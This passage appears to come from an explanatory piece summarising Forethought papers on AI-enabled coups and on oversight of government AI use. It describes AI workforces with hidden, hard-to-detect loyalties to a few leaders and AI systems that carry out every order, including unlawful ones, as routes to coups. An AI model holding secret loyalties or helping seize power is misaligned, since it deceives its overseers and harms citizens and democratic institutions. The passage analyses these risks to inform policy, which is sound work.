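The extra time is also useful only if people are there to use it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a workforce of AI systems could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, or have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Coups using such systems could occur even in established democracies. The paper recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that one hidden loyalty is less likely to affect every system.

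According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, legislatures often lack the access and expertise to check how agencies use AI, and companies may keep no record of what a government customer does with their models. Until now, officials who received an unlawful order could refuse it or carry it out slowly. If a government had already replaced them with AI systems that obeyed every order, they could do neither, even with an extra month.
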